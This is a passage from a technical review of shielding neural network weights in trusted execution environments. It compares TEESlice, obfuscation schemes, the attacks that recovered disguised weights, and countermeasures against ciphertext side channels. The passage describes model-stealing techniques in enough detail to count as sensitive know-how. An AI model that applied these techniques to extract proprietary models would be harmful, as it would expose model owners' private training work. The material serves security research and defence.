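According to Zhang and colleagues, the papers on DarkneTZ and Magnitude tested only weaker attackers, who did not start from a public model. The group's longer paper, *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), focuses on the stronger attacker.

The victim model returns only labels. To check that this is realistic, the researchers examined 24 popular Android apps that run neural networks on the phone, and none exposed confidence scores.

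The comparison has a good baseline: an attacker who faces a fully shielded network but starts from the same public model and makes the same number of queries. Any difference in results should therefore come from the exposed weights. The experiment in *HyperTheft* on a partly shielded transformer had no such baseline.

### Results of the benchmark

The main tests covered three image networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) on four datasets, giving 12 combinations. For each, the researchers divided the surrogate's accuracy by the accuracy an attacker reached against the fully shielded network, then averaged the 12 ratios. The table also shows one combination's results as percentages rather than ratios. The membership column gives the share of correct guesses, converted from the paper's average ratios; random guessing would score 50 per cent. The second-to-last row is TEESlice, the researchers'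 own method.

| Shielded part | System | Relative stealing accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Membership guesses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 4.28 | 96% | 70% |
| Deep layers | DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 88% | 64% |
| Shallow layers | Serdab | 4.03 | 94% | 67% |
| Largest weights | Magnitude | 3.91 | 90% | 62% |
| Random middle layers | SOTER | 3.76 | 93% | 58% |
| Non-linear layers, rest disguised | ShadowNet | 4.28 | 92% | 70% |
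| Private slices | TEESlice | 1.23 | 31% | 50% |
| Everything | | 1.00 | 20% | 50% |

None of the five older systems protects a model nearly as well as full shielding. SOTER does best on both measures, but it also puts the most layers in the TEE. ShadowNet's disguise hardly helped, because the attackers used the public model to undo it and recovered 95 per cent of the disguised weights.

Like the preprint, the published version gives the ratio for an unshielded network as 4.24 in the introduction, 4.26 in the text and 4.28 in the table, and TEESlice's as 1.24 in the text and 1.23 in the table. ShadowNet's 4.28 looks like a larger error. Averaging its 12 ratios gives about 3.98, while the same calculation reproduces the figures for the other four systems. Most of the gap comes from AlexNet on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, where the surrogate reached only 36 per cent. In ten of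 the 12 combinations, ShadowNet was still within five percentage points of no protection.

The ratios also depend on the attacker's accuracy against full shielding, which is low at 20 per cent on CIFAR-10. Random guessing scores 10 per cent, and a pretrained network can usually learn ten classes of photographs fairly well from a few hundred examples. A stronger baseline would shrink every ratio in the table, but the five systems would still protect the model poorly, because a surrogate with 88 to 94 per cent accuracy is nearly as good as the victim.

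The membership baseline is also too low, as it was in *HyperTheft*. AlexNet classified about 56 per cent of new CIFAR-100 images correctly, so guessing "member" whenever the label is right could succeed about 72 per cent of the time, even against a fully shielded network. The benchmark's 50 per cent is the result for one attack that works through a surrogate, and is not an upper limit on what labels can reveal.

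### The search for a better split

An owner could respond by shielding more of the network, so Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the shielded part in four of the systems (ShadowNet has no such setting). They looked for the smallest size that reduced the attack's success to its level under full shielding. They measured size as the share of the network's additions and multiplications that run in the TEE.

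For AlexNet with deep layers shielded, the share of computation that had to be shielded was 39 per cent on STL10 and on UTKFace, a set of portraits, but 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The share varied just as irregularly for other networks and systems. On average over the 12 combinations, stopping model stealing required shielding 82 per cent of the computation with deep layers, 95 per cent with shallow layers, 91 per cent with the largest weights and 95 per cent with random middle layers.

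Shares that large leave little reason to split the network at all. The researchers cite an estimate that a TEE computes about 30 times more slowly than a graphics processor. If a share f of the work runs in the TEE and nothing else costs time, the network takes

(1 − f) + 30f

times as long as it would on the graphics processor alone. Shielding everything makes it 30 times slower, shielding 82 per cent about 25 times, and shielding 39 per cent about 12 times.

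Membership inference is easier to stop. When deep layers were shielded, protecting an average of 17 per cent of the computation was enough, and no case needed more than 24 per cent. Shielding only those layers might satisfy an owner who worries about the privacy of the training data but not about model theft, though the doubt about the 50 per cent baseline still applies.

An owner would have to attack each new model at many settings to find the right split, because it changed with the network and the data. Zhang and colleagues blame the order of work in all of these systems, where the owner trains the network on private data before deciding what to shield. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so whatever the owner leaves unshielded contains some information from the private data, and no rule for choosing layers can remove it afterwards.

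### TEESlice

TEESlice instead splits the network before any private training. The owner leaves the weights of a public model, the backbone, unchanged and trains small additional layers, the private slices, on the private task. The graphics processor then holds only the backbone's public weights.

Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a result into a nearby later layer. A slice is about 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds. The owner starts with slices between all pairs of layers that are close enough together, and multiplies each slice's output by an importance factor. Training adjusts the slices and these factors together, penalizing both errors and complexity.

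The owner first removes every slice whose factor is below 0.05. In each later round, if the network still has at least 99 per cent of the original victim's accuracy, the owner removes the least important slices and retrains the rest. Otherwise, the owner continues training without removing any slices. The owner deploys the last version that met the accuracy target.

The average loss of accuracy was well under 1 per cent for ResNet18 and VGG16, but on CIFAR-100 ResNet18 fell from 79.9 to 76.8 per cent, missing the target of 99 per cent of the original accuracy. An earlier system, eNNclave, also used public layers outside the TEE but trained only a private last layer. In the researchers' tests, it lost 34 per cent of its accuracy on average.

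### Hiding the numbers that pass to the graphics processor

The backbone's weights are public, but the numbers that flow through it depend on the private slices. TEESlice therefore masks them before they leave the TEE. It rounds each input h to an 8-bit whole number, adds a random number r, and sends

e = (h + r) mod p

where p is a large prime and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The graphics processor applies the layer's weights to e. The TEE subtracts what the same weights give for r, and the result for h remains.

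Suppose a layer has the single weight 3, the input is 5, the mask is 200 and the prime p is 257. The TEE sends 5 + 200 = 205. The graphics processor returns 3 × 205 = 615, which leaves a remainder of 101 when divided by 257. The TEE has already computed 3 × 200 = 600, which leaves a remainder of 86. Subtracting gives 15, which is 3 × 5. The prime must be larger than any result the layer can produce, since a true answer of 300 would come back as 43.

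A dishonest host could return wrong results, so TEESlice can also check the results it receives. It picks a random vector s and stores Ws, where W is the layer's weight matrix. When the graphics processor returns y as the product hW, the TEE compares y·s with h·(Ws). This takes far fewer multiplications than computing hW again.

The mask r protects h only if the TEE never reuses it. Otherwise, the host could subtract two masked inputs and learn the difference between the real ones. But computing the layer's result for a new r takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself. Zhang and colleagues have the model's provider or the TEE do this in advance, and don't count it in the running time. This is reasonable for a phone that runs the network occasionally. A busy machine would run out of prepared masks, and the TEE would have to do the work that the split was meant to avoid.

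Designs that use masks sparingly carry an additional risk. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) finds that a range of systems follow the same cycle of masking data, computing on it outside the TEE and restoring the result, and examines the weaknesses of precomputing the noise.

### TEESlice's security and cost

TEESlice's ratio averaged 1.23 and ranged from 0.71 to 2.11. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 31 per cent, against 15 per cent under full shielding. The two attacks used differently structured surrogates, which may explain some of the gap. In a further experiment on CIFAR-100, the attacker made between 50 and 30,000 queries, and a statistical test found no difference between TEESlice and full shielding.

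The design is a stronger argument than these numbers. The attacker already has the backbone, so reading it from the graphics processor reveals nothing about the private data except which backbone the owner chose and where the slices attach. This holds as long as the masks are fresh and the TEE does not leak.

The private slices accounted for 5 per cent of the network's computation on average, and at most 12.5 per cent. On a desktop with a 2017-era Core i7-8700 and a GTX 1080 graphics card, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second. Networks run entirely in SGX processed 1.6 to 7.7, and unshielded ones 103 to 495.

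Zhang and colleagues report that TEESlice is 18 times faster on average than full shielding, but the VGG16 results inflate this figure. TEESlice used ResNet18 as the backbone for every task, even when the fully shielded model was VGG16, and ResNet18 is about five times faster than VGG16 inside the enclave. An owner who can accept ResNet18 could also shield all of it. TEESlice was 5 to 11 times faster than a fully shielded ResNet18, with an average of about 7.6.

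The graphics processor accounted for only 3 per cent of TEESlice's running time, so a faster one would hardly help. The slices took 40 per cent, data transfers 36 per cent and the backbone's non-linear layers, which stay in the TEE, 21 per cent.

### From slices to language models

Tests of TEESlice also covered BART, a language model, on three text-classification tasks. The surrogates averaged 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 per cent under full shielding and 81 per cent with no protection.

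For larger language models, Zhang and colleagues suggest using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices, together called an adapter, to a weight matrix. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, narrow matrices of 768 × 16 and 16 × 768 contain 24,576 weights in total, about 4 per cent of the original's 589,824. Training on private data changes only the adapters, so they can serve as private slices.

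*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes shielding every adapter as a common defence and reports that it causes excessive delays because data has to travel so often between the host and the TEE. AegisGuard shields only the adapters that matter most to a thief and sends the rest to the graphics processor. This saves time but again places privately trained weights outside the TEE, the practice that the 2024 benchmark identified as the root of the problem.

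### Weights in disguise

Many recent designs for language models follow ShadowNet instead. They scramble nearly all of the weights, compute with them on the graphics processor, and keep the key to the scrambling in the TEE. The scrambling has to be quick to undo, because using the graphics processor saves no time if the TEE takes as long to reverse the scrambling as it would to do the matrix multiplication itself.

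*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined nine such schemes. Eight rely mainly on shuffling the columns of a weight matrix or multiplying columns by secret numbers. Neither operation changes a column's direction as a vector. Fine-tuning hardly changes it either, because the model has to keep the general abilities it started with. Each disguised column therefore still points in almost exactly the same direction as its counterpart in the public model.

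Suppose the public matrix has columns (1.0, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0.9), and fine-tuning changes them to (1.02, 0.19) and (−0.31, 0.92). The owner swaps the two new columns, then multiplies the one now in first place by 3 and the other by 0.5. The host sees (−0.93, 2.76) and (0.51, 0.095).

The attacker compares the directions of two columns using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the first exposed column, the cosine is −0.13 with the first public column and above 0.999 with the second, so the attacker can tell that the columns were swapped. The exposed column is also 3.07 times as long as the matching public column. Dividing it by 3.07 gives (−0.30, 0.90), close to the private (−0.31, 0.92). Training on a few labelled queries corrects the lengths further.

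This attack, ArrowMatch, restored more than 99 per cent of the columns to their original positions. The researchers tested it on a vision transformer, BERT and two sizes of GPT-2, with five of the disguises. The surrogates were on average 1.67 times as accurate as those of an attacker facing a fully shielded model, compared with 1.70 times for an unprotected model. An attacker who used the disguised weights without undoing the disguise did worse than one who ignored them. Earlier papers had run that naive attack and taken its failure as evidence of security.

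The ratios of 1.70 here and 4.28 in the earlier benchmark both describe an unprotected model. They differ because the attacker against full shielding did much better here, reaching 52 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer. Ratios from different papers are therefore not comparable.

### ArrowCloak and the attack that broke it

To hide the directions, Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak. It mixes the private columns into one secret column v, and replaces each private column w with

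pw + qv

where p and q are secret numbers chosen separately for each column. Then it shuffles the columns. For an input x, the graphics processor returns p(x·w) + q(x·v). The TEE computes x·v once, subtracts the right multiple of it from every result, and divides by p. For a 768 × 768 matrix, x·v takes 768 multiplications, compared with 589,824 for the whole layer.

ArrowCloak reduced the attack's average ratio to 1.10. The largest model tested, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, took 6.4 seconds per input on the same kind of desktop used to test TEESlice, compared with 23.3 seconds when it ran entirely inside SGX.

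Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke this protection about a year later in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. They observed that every disguised column contains a multiple of the same v. An attacker can find this shared direction with singular value decomposition, a standard technique, and remove it from every column. In a 768-dimensional space, this leaves 767 dimensions, which is enough to match the columns with their public counterparts as before.

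The attack found the right partner for 99.92 to 100 per cent of the columns across six combinations of model and task, without any queries. For the classification tasks, the rebuilt models gave the same answer as the victim on 94 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs.

ArrowCloak was presented with an argument that breaking it was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that each contain a small random error. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard and base encryption schemes on it. Liu and colleagues found that the argument shows only that the attacker's task can be written in the form of LWE. This doesn't establish that the task is hard, because easy problems can often be written in the form of hard ones. A proof would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. They also found that the equation no longer holds after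 the conversion to whole numbers, and that the matrices are not random in the way LWE requires.

Using more secret columns protects the model better but requires more computation. With 512 of them on a two-class task, the rebuilt BERT agreed with the victim only 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance, although the attack still matched nearly all of the columns. But correcting for 512 columns takes 2 × 768 × 512, or about 786,000, multiplications for each input to a 768 × 768 layer, which is more than running the layer inside the TEE would take.

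*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a related mask, which covers every weight but is built from a small number of secret factors. The paper reports a relative stealing accuracy of 0.94, compared with at least 3.37 for earlier methods, and a running time of 1.49 times the baseline. Liu and colleagues attacked ArrowCloak and an extension of it, not LoRO, but their results are a reason to doubt masks with so few independent parts.

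According to *SLIM*, a later paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues, the disguises with security guarantees are slow and the fast ones are insecure. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes the defences as heuristic combinations of algebraic tricks, and the attacks on them as products of expert intuition. If so, a scheme may remain unbroken only because no expert with the right intuition has tried to attack it.

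### What the benchmarks assume about the TEE

All of these experiments measure what leaks through the exposed part of the network. Zhang and colleagues treat everything inside the TEE as secure and explicitly exclude side channels. Their safest setting, with a ratio of 1.00, is a fully shielded network that reveals only labels. *HyperTheft* and *CIPHERSTEAL* attack fully shielded networks and report that the ciphertext reveals much more than labels.

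The difference could be large. The small surrogates in *HyperTheft* reached 68 to 73 per cent on ten ImageNet classes, while the benchmark's attacker reached 20 per cent against a fully shielded ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. If the ciphertext attack worked equally well on that task, the ratio for full shielding would be about 3.5, close to the ratios for partial shielding. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and the earlier doubts about the *HyperTheft* experiments also apply.

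Each line of research studies one leak and sets the other aside, so the two do not contradict each other. Yuan, who led *HyperTheft*, also worked on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues say that TEESlice can be combined with defences against side channels, and Wang and colleagues say the same of ArrowCloak, but neither paper tests such a combination.

A partly shielded network can leak in both ways. The host reads the exposed weights directly, and the shielded part still writes repeated values to encrypted memory, as in Yuan and colleagues' attack on a transformer's shielded attention layers. Splitting the network can also make the ciphertext easier to interpret. In DarkneTZ, the graphics processor computes the numbers that enter the shielded part, so the host knows them exactly. This makes the earlier ReLU exercise, in which known inputs narrowed down the hidden weights, more realistic.

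TEESlice uses public backbone weights, so the trace can reveal nothing secret about them. But everything private sits in a small set of slices, so a network like the one in *HyperTheft* would have far fewer weights to generate. The non-linear layers, which cause many of the collisions, also remain in the TEE. It is an open question whether a trace from the slices contains enough information to rebuild them.

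The evidence is stronger for leaks through exposed weights than for leaks through ciphertext. Reading exposed weights requires only control of the machine, and the benchmark's attacks produced working copies of the victim models in nearly every test. The ciphertext attacks need more access, and researchers have tested them mostly on simulated traces.

TEESlice and ArrowCloak both ran on a Core i7-8700, which has the original SGX encryption, so the ciphertext attacks would fail there. Moving either system to a current server with deterministic encryption would provide more speed and enclave memory, but would also introduce a leak that neither set of security tests covers.

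## Tests of countermeasures

The ciphertext leak requires an attacker who can see the ciphertext and a program that writes the same value to the same address more than once. Intel and AMD have worked on hiding the ciphertext from the host's software, while academic researchers have worked on preventing the repeated writes and have tested their tools mainly on cryptographic software.

### Blocking reads by the host's software

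On Intel TDX, a host that reads a protected virtual machine's memory gets a fixed pattern instead of ciphertext. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the keys for this memory work only in a special processor mode that Intel's TDX module uses to run and manage protected machines.

AMD's equivalent is the Ciphertext Hiding option on Zen 5 processors. AMD's table of features by processor generation lists it for the EPYC 8005 series but not for any earlier one. When the option is on, a host that reads protected memory gets a string of 1s, according to Bonzini's note on the change that added support for it to KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor.

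The host has to switch on Ciphertext Hiding. A KVM setting reserves a number of slots for virtual machines that use it, and machines with the older SEV-ES protection can't run in those slots. Because the owner doesn't trust the host, the owner should send the weights only after verifying that Ciphertext Hiding is on.

AMD has also strengthened the encryption, but the leak remains. Its table shows a move from 128-bit to 256-bit encryption with the EPYC 8004 and 9004 series. The longer key is harder to guess, but equal data still produces equal ciphertext. Since the second EPYC generation, AMD has also mixed a random number, chosen when the machine starts, into the address mask. This makes a dictionary of known ciphertexts useless after a restart, but repeats within one session remain visible.

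Blocking the host's reads should add almost no overhead to a network, since the network's own reads are unaffected. But it can't stop a device on the memory bus from reading the encrypted data, as TEE.fail showed.

### Masking values before they reach memory

Changing the stored data at every write also changes the ciphertext, regardless of who observes it. *Cipherfix* does this by modifying a compiled program. It first runs the program on several inputs to track which instructions handle secret data. It then changes those instructions to XOR each secret value with a new random mask before writing it to memory. The program stores the masks in a separate area and XORs the stored value with the same mask to recover the original.

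Suppose a program writes the value 0110 twice to the same address:

| | Value | New mask | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First write | 0110 | 1011 | 1101 |
| Second write | 0110 | 0010 | 0100 |

With masks, the second write changes the stored data from 1101 to 0100, so the ciphertext changes and the host records a 0 instead of the collision it would see without masks. To read the value, the program computes 0100 ⊕ 0010 = 0110. Masking also protects a ReLU output of zero, because the program stores a different random string each time.

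The masks have to be long enough that they rarely repeat. A one-byte mask has only 256 possible values, so the first repeat at an address is likely after about 16 writes. The host can also see the ciphertext of the masks, so if a mask and the masked value both repeat, it can tell that the original value has repeated too. In a test on AES encryption, where about two-thirds of the writes were one byte long, several thousand collisions remained. Cipherfix-Enhanced, a version that widens short writes to four bytes, eliminated them all. Networks that store 8-bit numbers one at a time would need this version.

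Masking may also fail to hide zeros. Zero XORed with a mask is the mask itself, so the program stores the same string in the data and mask areas. The two ciphertexts normally differ, but a host could compare the areas by moving pages, as in Relocate-Vote. In Cipherfix's test setup, a value and its mask have the same position within their pages. A host on an older AMD server might therefore be able to recognise a 16-byte block of zeros. This follows from the two designs but is not a demonstrated attack.

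The slowdown depends heavily on how the program generates its masks. The table shows running time as a multiple of the original, averaged over 15 cryptographic routines and one text decoder.

| Version | One round of AES | XorShift128+ | Processor's random-number instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipherfix-Fast | 2.4 | 2.7 | 16.8 |
| Cipherfix-Base | 3.9 | 4.0 | 17.3 |
| Cipherfix-Enhanced | 5.1 | 5.3 | 17.5 |

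Cipherfix-Base uses extra memory to record which bytes are secret. Cipherfix-Fast avoids this by giving public bytes a mask of zero, which leaks a little more. The paper recommends the Enhanced version for most purposes and suggests XorShift128+, a fast and well-studied random-number generator, as a compromise between speed and security.

Programs that access memory more often slow down more. With the recommended combination, the RSA code in mbedTLS took 6.3 times as long as before. The RSA code in WolfSSL, which makes roughly a tenth as many memory accesses, took 4.9 times as long.

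### Adding a counter to each block

Producing random masks takes most of Cipherfix's extra time. A counter would be much faster, but XORing a counter into the data is unsafe. If the counter goes from 0110 to 0111 while the value goes from 0000 to 0001, the program stores 0110 both times. The host sees a collision and can infer that the value changed.

Pätschke, Wichelmann and Eisenbarth (2025), in *ZEBRAFIX*, avoid this by storing the counter next to the data. Each 16-byte block holds an 8-byte counter and up to 8 bytes of data, and the program writes both at once. The counter rises by one at every write, so a block can't repeat for about 18 billion billion writes. Because AES scrambles the whole block, changing only the counter gives a completely different ciphertext. All addresses share one counter, which should also make it hard to find matching blocks by moving pages.

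Zebrafix multiplied running time by an average of 1.3 on two cryptographic routines and the text decoder, compared with 4.2 and 21.8 for two versions of Cipherfix. The Zebrafix average leaves out a fourth routine, the ChaCha20 cipher, which took 2.1 times as long. Including it would raise the average to about 1.5.

Memory use grew fivefold on average. Even a single byte gets its own block, so a 32-bit number takes 16 bytes instead of four. Pätschke and colleagues say that packing the data more tightly would help, but the compiler would need to know exactly what type of data each pointer refers to. In C, programmers often convert one type to another, and some of these conversions have to be fixed by hand.

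Zebrafix also doesn't yet support vector instructions that write more than eight bytes at once. Pätschke and colleagues don't expect supporting them to cause any particular slowdown, but neural networks depend on these instructions for speed, so that expectation would need testing. About 25 writes in the test programs remained unprotected, and a developer would have to check whether any of them leaked.

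### Keeping secrets in registers

A value that never leaves the processor has no ciphertext, so *CipherGuard* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified compiler that can keep some secrets in eight vector registers and mask the rest. The paper tests 16 routines from cryptographic libraries on an AMD server with SEV-SNP, using this version and two others that only use masks.

The version that used registers took 1.76 times as long as the original code on average. The one with masks prepared in advance took 2.53 times as long, and the one that generated masks as it ran took 2.78 or 3.10 times as long, depending on the generator. Registers helped most when they held values that a loop updates repeatedly. In some routines they made the program slower, because other parts of the code needed those registers.

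This approach suits a network's running sums well because a loop updates each sum many times. But fast matrix code already uses the vector registers for its arithmetic, so reserving eight of them could slow that code considerably.

CipherGuard's table of masks is also too small for many networks. By default it covers one megabyte of memory outside the stack, which is plenty for cryptographic keys. The first layer of ResNet turns a standard ImageNet picture into 64 grids of 112 × 112 numbers, which take up about 3.2 MB at 32 bits per number. Jiang and colleagues describe a larger table that handles overlaps, and found it added little time in a simulation.

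The version with prepared masks saves time by adding 3 to the old mask at each write instead of choosing a new one. This avoids the collision between 0 and 1 described above, but other pairs of values can still collide. If the mask goes from 0100 to 0111 while the value goes from 0000 to 0011, the stored string is 0100 both times. But writing the same value twice in a row always changes the stored string, which matters more for a network with many zeros.

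Cipherfix, Zebrafix and CipherGuard all rely on the operating system inside the virtual machine to protect registers when it saves them to memory. The 2022 attack on a web server's key exploited an operating system that lacked this protection.

### Hiding addresses and instructions as well

In *OBELIX*, Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues (2025) tried to close several leaks at once. Their tool splits a program into code blocks with the same pattern of instructions, and stores the blocks and the data in oblivious RAM. A host that interrupts the program after every instruction then can't tell which block is running or which data it uses. To prevent collisions, Obelix adds counters to the stored data and keeps changing the addresses of its working areas.

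This would protect against many of the leaks through page accesses and branches, including those from the exponential function's different paths. It might also hide much of a network's structure. But the full version made the test programs 171 to 88,852 times slower.

One of those programs multiplies small matrices, which makes it the closest test to a neural network. Its running time rose from 0.053 to 38 microseconds, a factor of 708. At that rate, a one-second run of a network would take almost 12 minutes. The slowdown would probably be greater for a real network, because each access to oblivious RAM takes longer when there is more data to hide.

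Preventing collisions accounts for very little of this slowdown, since the matrix program was already 660 times slower without that protection. An owner who doesn't mind revealing the network's structure can use code with fixed addresses and needs only the protection against repeats, which adds much less overhead.

### A rough estimate for neural networks

None of the four tools' papers measures a neural network. The following figures are therefore rough calculations, not test results.

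In an example from Cipherfix, masking turns a single instruction that changes a number in memory into 11 instructions. If a neural network layer's code used five instructions for each multiplication, one of which added the product to a sum in memory, masking the sum would raise the total to 15 instructions per multiplication, and the layer would take about three times as long.

If the code kept each sum in a register until the sum was complete, it would make 1,000 masked writes instead of a million. Masking would then add 10,000 instructions, or 0.2 per cent, to the original five million. Keeping sums in registers would also remove the running-sum leak, so the masks would only have to protect finished outputs such as ReLU zeros.

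Tools that mask all secret data would also mask the weights, so the program would have to read the masks as well. For Llama2 with seven billion 16-bit weights, a current Xeon needs at least 45 milliseconds per token to read the weights. Reading an equal amount of masks would double this to about 91 milliseconds, and also reading Cipherfix-Base's record of which bytes are secret would raise it to about 137. With Zebrafix's present layout, each two-byte weight would occupy 16 bytes, and the minimum would rise to about 365 milliseconds.

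The weights cause no collisions during a run, so they don't need masks. This model has seven billion weights but produces only about two million intermediate results per token, so masking only those results might add an overhead of a few per cent.

A general-purpose tool could therefore make a network three or more times slower, while code written for that network might avoid most of the slowdown. Developers would have to write and check such code for every routine that handles intermediate results, including the copying and summing routines that many layers share.

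### Adding noise to intermediate results

Networks usually tolerate small errors, so a program could add a little random noise to its intermediate results instead of masking them. Yuan and colleagues propose this in *HyperTheft* but don't report a test. If a ReLU unit outputs zero twice, the program might store 0.00002 the first time and −0.00007 the second. The ciphertext then changes even though the result is practically the same.

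The program has to add the noise after ReLU. If it adds noise to −0.53 before ReLU, the sum is still negative and ReLU turns it into exactly zero. The program also has to add new noise each time it writes a value, even if the value hasn't changed. In the earlier max-pooling example, it stores the largest number so far, 0.9, three times in a row. If it added noise only once, it would write the same noisy number three times and still reveal the repeats.

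Limited precision can undo the protection, because very small noise disappears in rounding when the program adds it to a large number. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so the noise would have to be large enough to move a result by at least one step, which could make the network less accurate.

The host can't average the noisy numbers because it sees only their ciphertexts, but it can count how often the ciphertexts match. Suppose the noise has 10,000 equally likely values, and the program writes zero plus noise to the same address 200 times. Those writes form 19,900 pairs, of which about two should match by chance. If the values before noise were widely scattered instead, there would be almost no matches. With enough recordings, the host could therefore tell a location that is usually zero from one that isn't, though it would learn much less from a single run.

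Adding noise would not necessarily have much less overhead than masking, since both need a new random number for each write. It does avoid the need to store and remove masks. Noise would also eliminate exact zeros, which could help against the timing leak in Intel's matrix unit but would stop a program from saving time by skipping those zeros.

### Fresh encryption in hardware

Bringing back the counters of the first SGX processors would fix the problem without changing the network's code. TDX has an integrity check instead of these counters. According to *KVM*, a discussion on the Linux developers' mailing list, the processor computes a 28-bit tag for each line of protected memory and stores it in bits normally used to correct memory errors. The processor checks the tag when it reads the line, and a mismatch can cause an error or shut the machine down.

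A random change to the memory has only about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check. But even with the tag, the same data still gives the same ciphertext, and a device that only listens never triggers the check. If the tag depends only on the data, the address and the key, an attacker can also pass the check by restoring an old line together with its old tag.

By the earlier estimate, SGX-style counters and their integrity tree would take up about 14 per cent of protected memory. Leaving out the tree would save little space but would avoid the delay of checking it. Counters without a tree would defeat an attacker who only observes memory traffic, such as the one in WireTap, but would not reliably stop one who can restore an old counter value.

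### Label-only answers and private slices

Returning only labels does not stop *HyperTheft* or *CIPHERSTEAL*, because neither attack uses the network's outputs. It does help against an attacker who queries the network to improve a surrogate obtained with *HyperTheft*, because each query returns less information.

TEESlice's private slices still write to encrypted memory, and users' inputs still influence what they write. But the slices are small, so masking them could add less running time than masking a whole model. In the TEESlice tests, the slices and the non-linear layers took up 61 per cent of the running time. If masking made those parts three times slower, the whole system would take about 2.2 times as long. It would still be about 3.4 times faster than running all of ResNet18 in the enclave without masks. This is another rough estimate, based on timings from an older processor that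 doesn't have the ciphertext leak.

TEESlice already adds a random number to each result before sending it to the graphics processor. This hides repeats in the copy it sends, but the program may first have written the unmasked result to encrypted memory. Computing the result and adding the random number in registers, without writing to memory in between, would avoid this for results that only the graphics processor needs. Results that a slice also uses would still need a separate mask.

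### Comparison of the fixes

The costs in the table are running times relative to unprotected code unless it says otherwise.

| Fix | Leak addressed | Measured cost | Tested on neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read blocking in TDX | Ciphertext read by host software | 5.5–10.7% for all of TDX, on one processor | Cost only |
| AMD's Ciphertext Hiding | Ciphertext read by host software | Probably little, since it affects only the host's reads | No |
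| Random masks, *Cipherfix* | Repeated values | 2.4–17.5 times on average | No |
| Masks and registers, Jiang and colleagues | Repeated values | 1.76–3.10 times on average | No |
| Counters next to data, Pätschke and colleagues | Repeated values | 1.3 times on average, with five times the memory | No |
| Oblivious RAM, Wichelmann and colleagues | Repeated values, addresses and instruction patterns | 171–88,852 times | Only a small matrix multiplication |
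| Noise on intermediate results | Repeated values | None reported in *HyperTheft* | None reported in *HyperTheft* |
| SGX-style counters for large memory | Repeated values and replayed data | Estimate only: 14% of protected memory | No |
| Label-only answers | Stealing through queries, not ciphertext | No added computation | Yes; *HyperTheft* works without any answers |
| Private slices | Exposed private weights | About 7.6 times faster than full shielding of ResNet18 | Yes, but not against ciphertext attacks |
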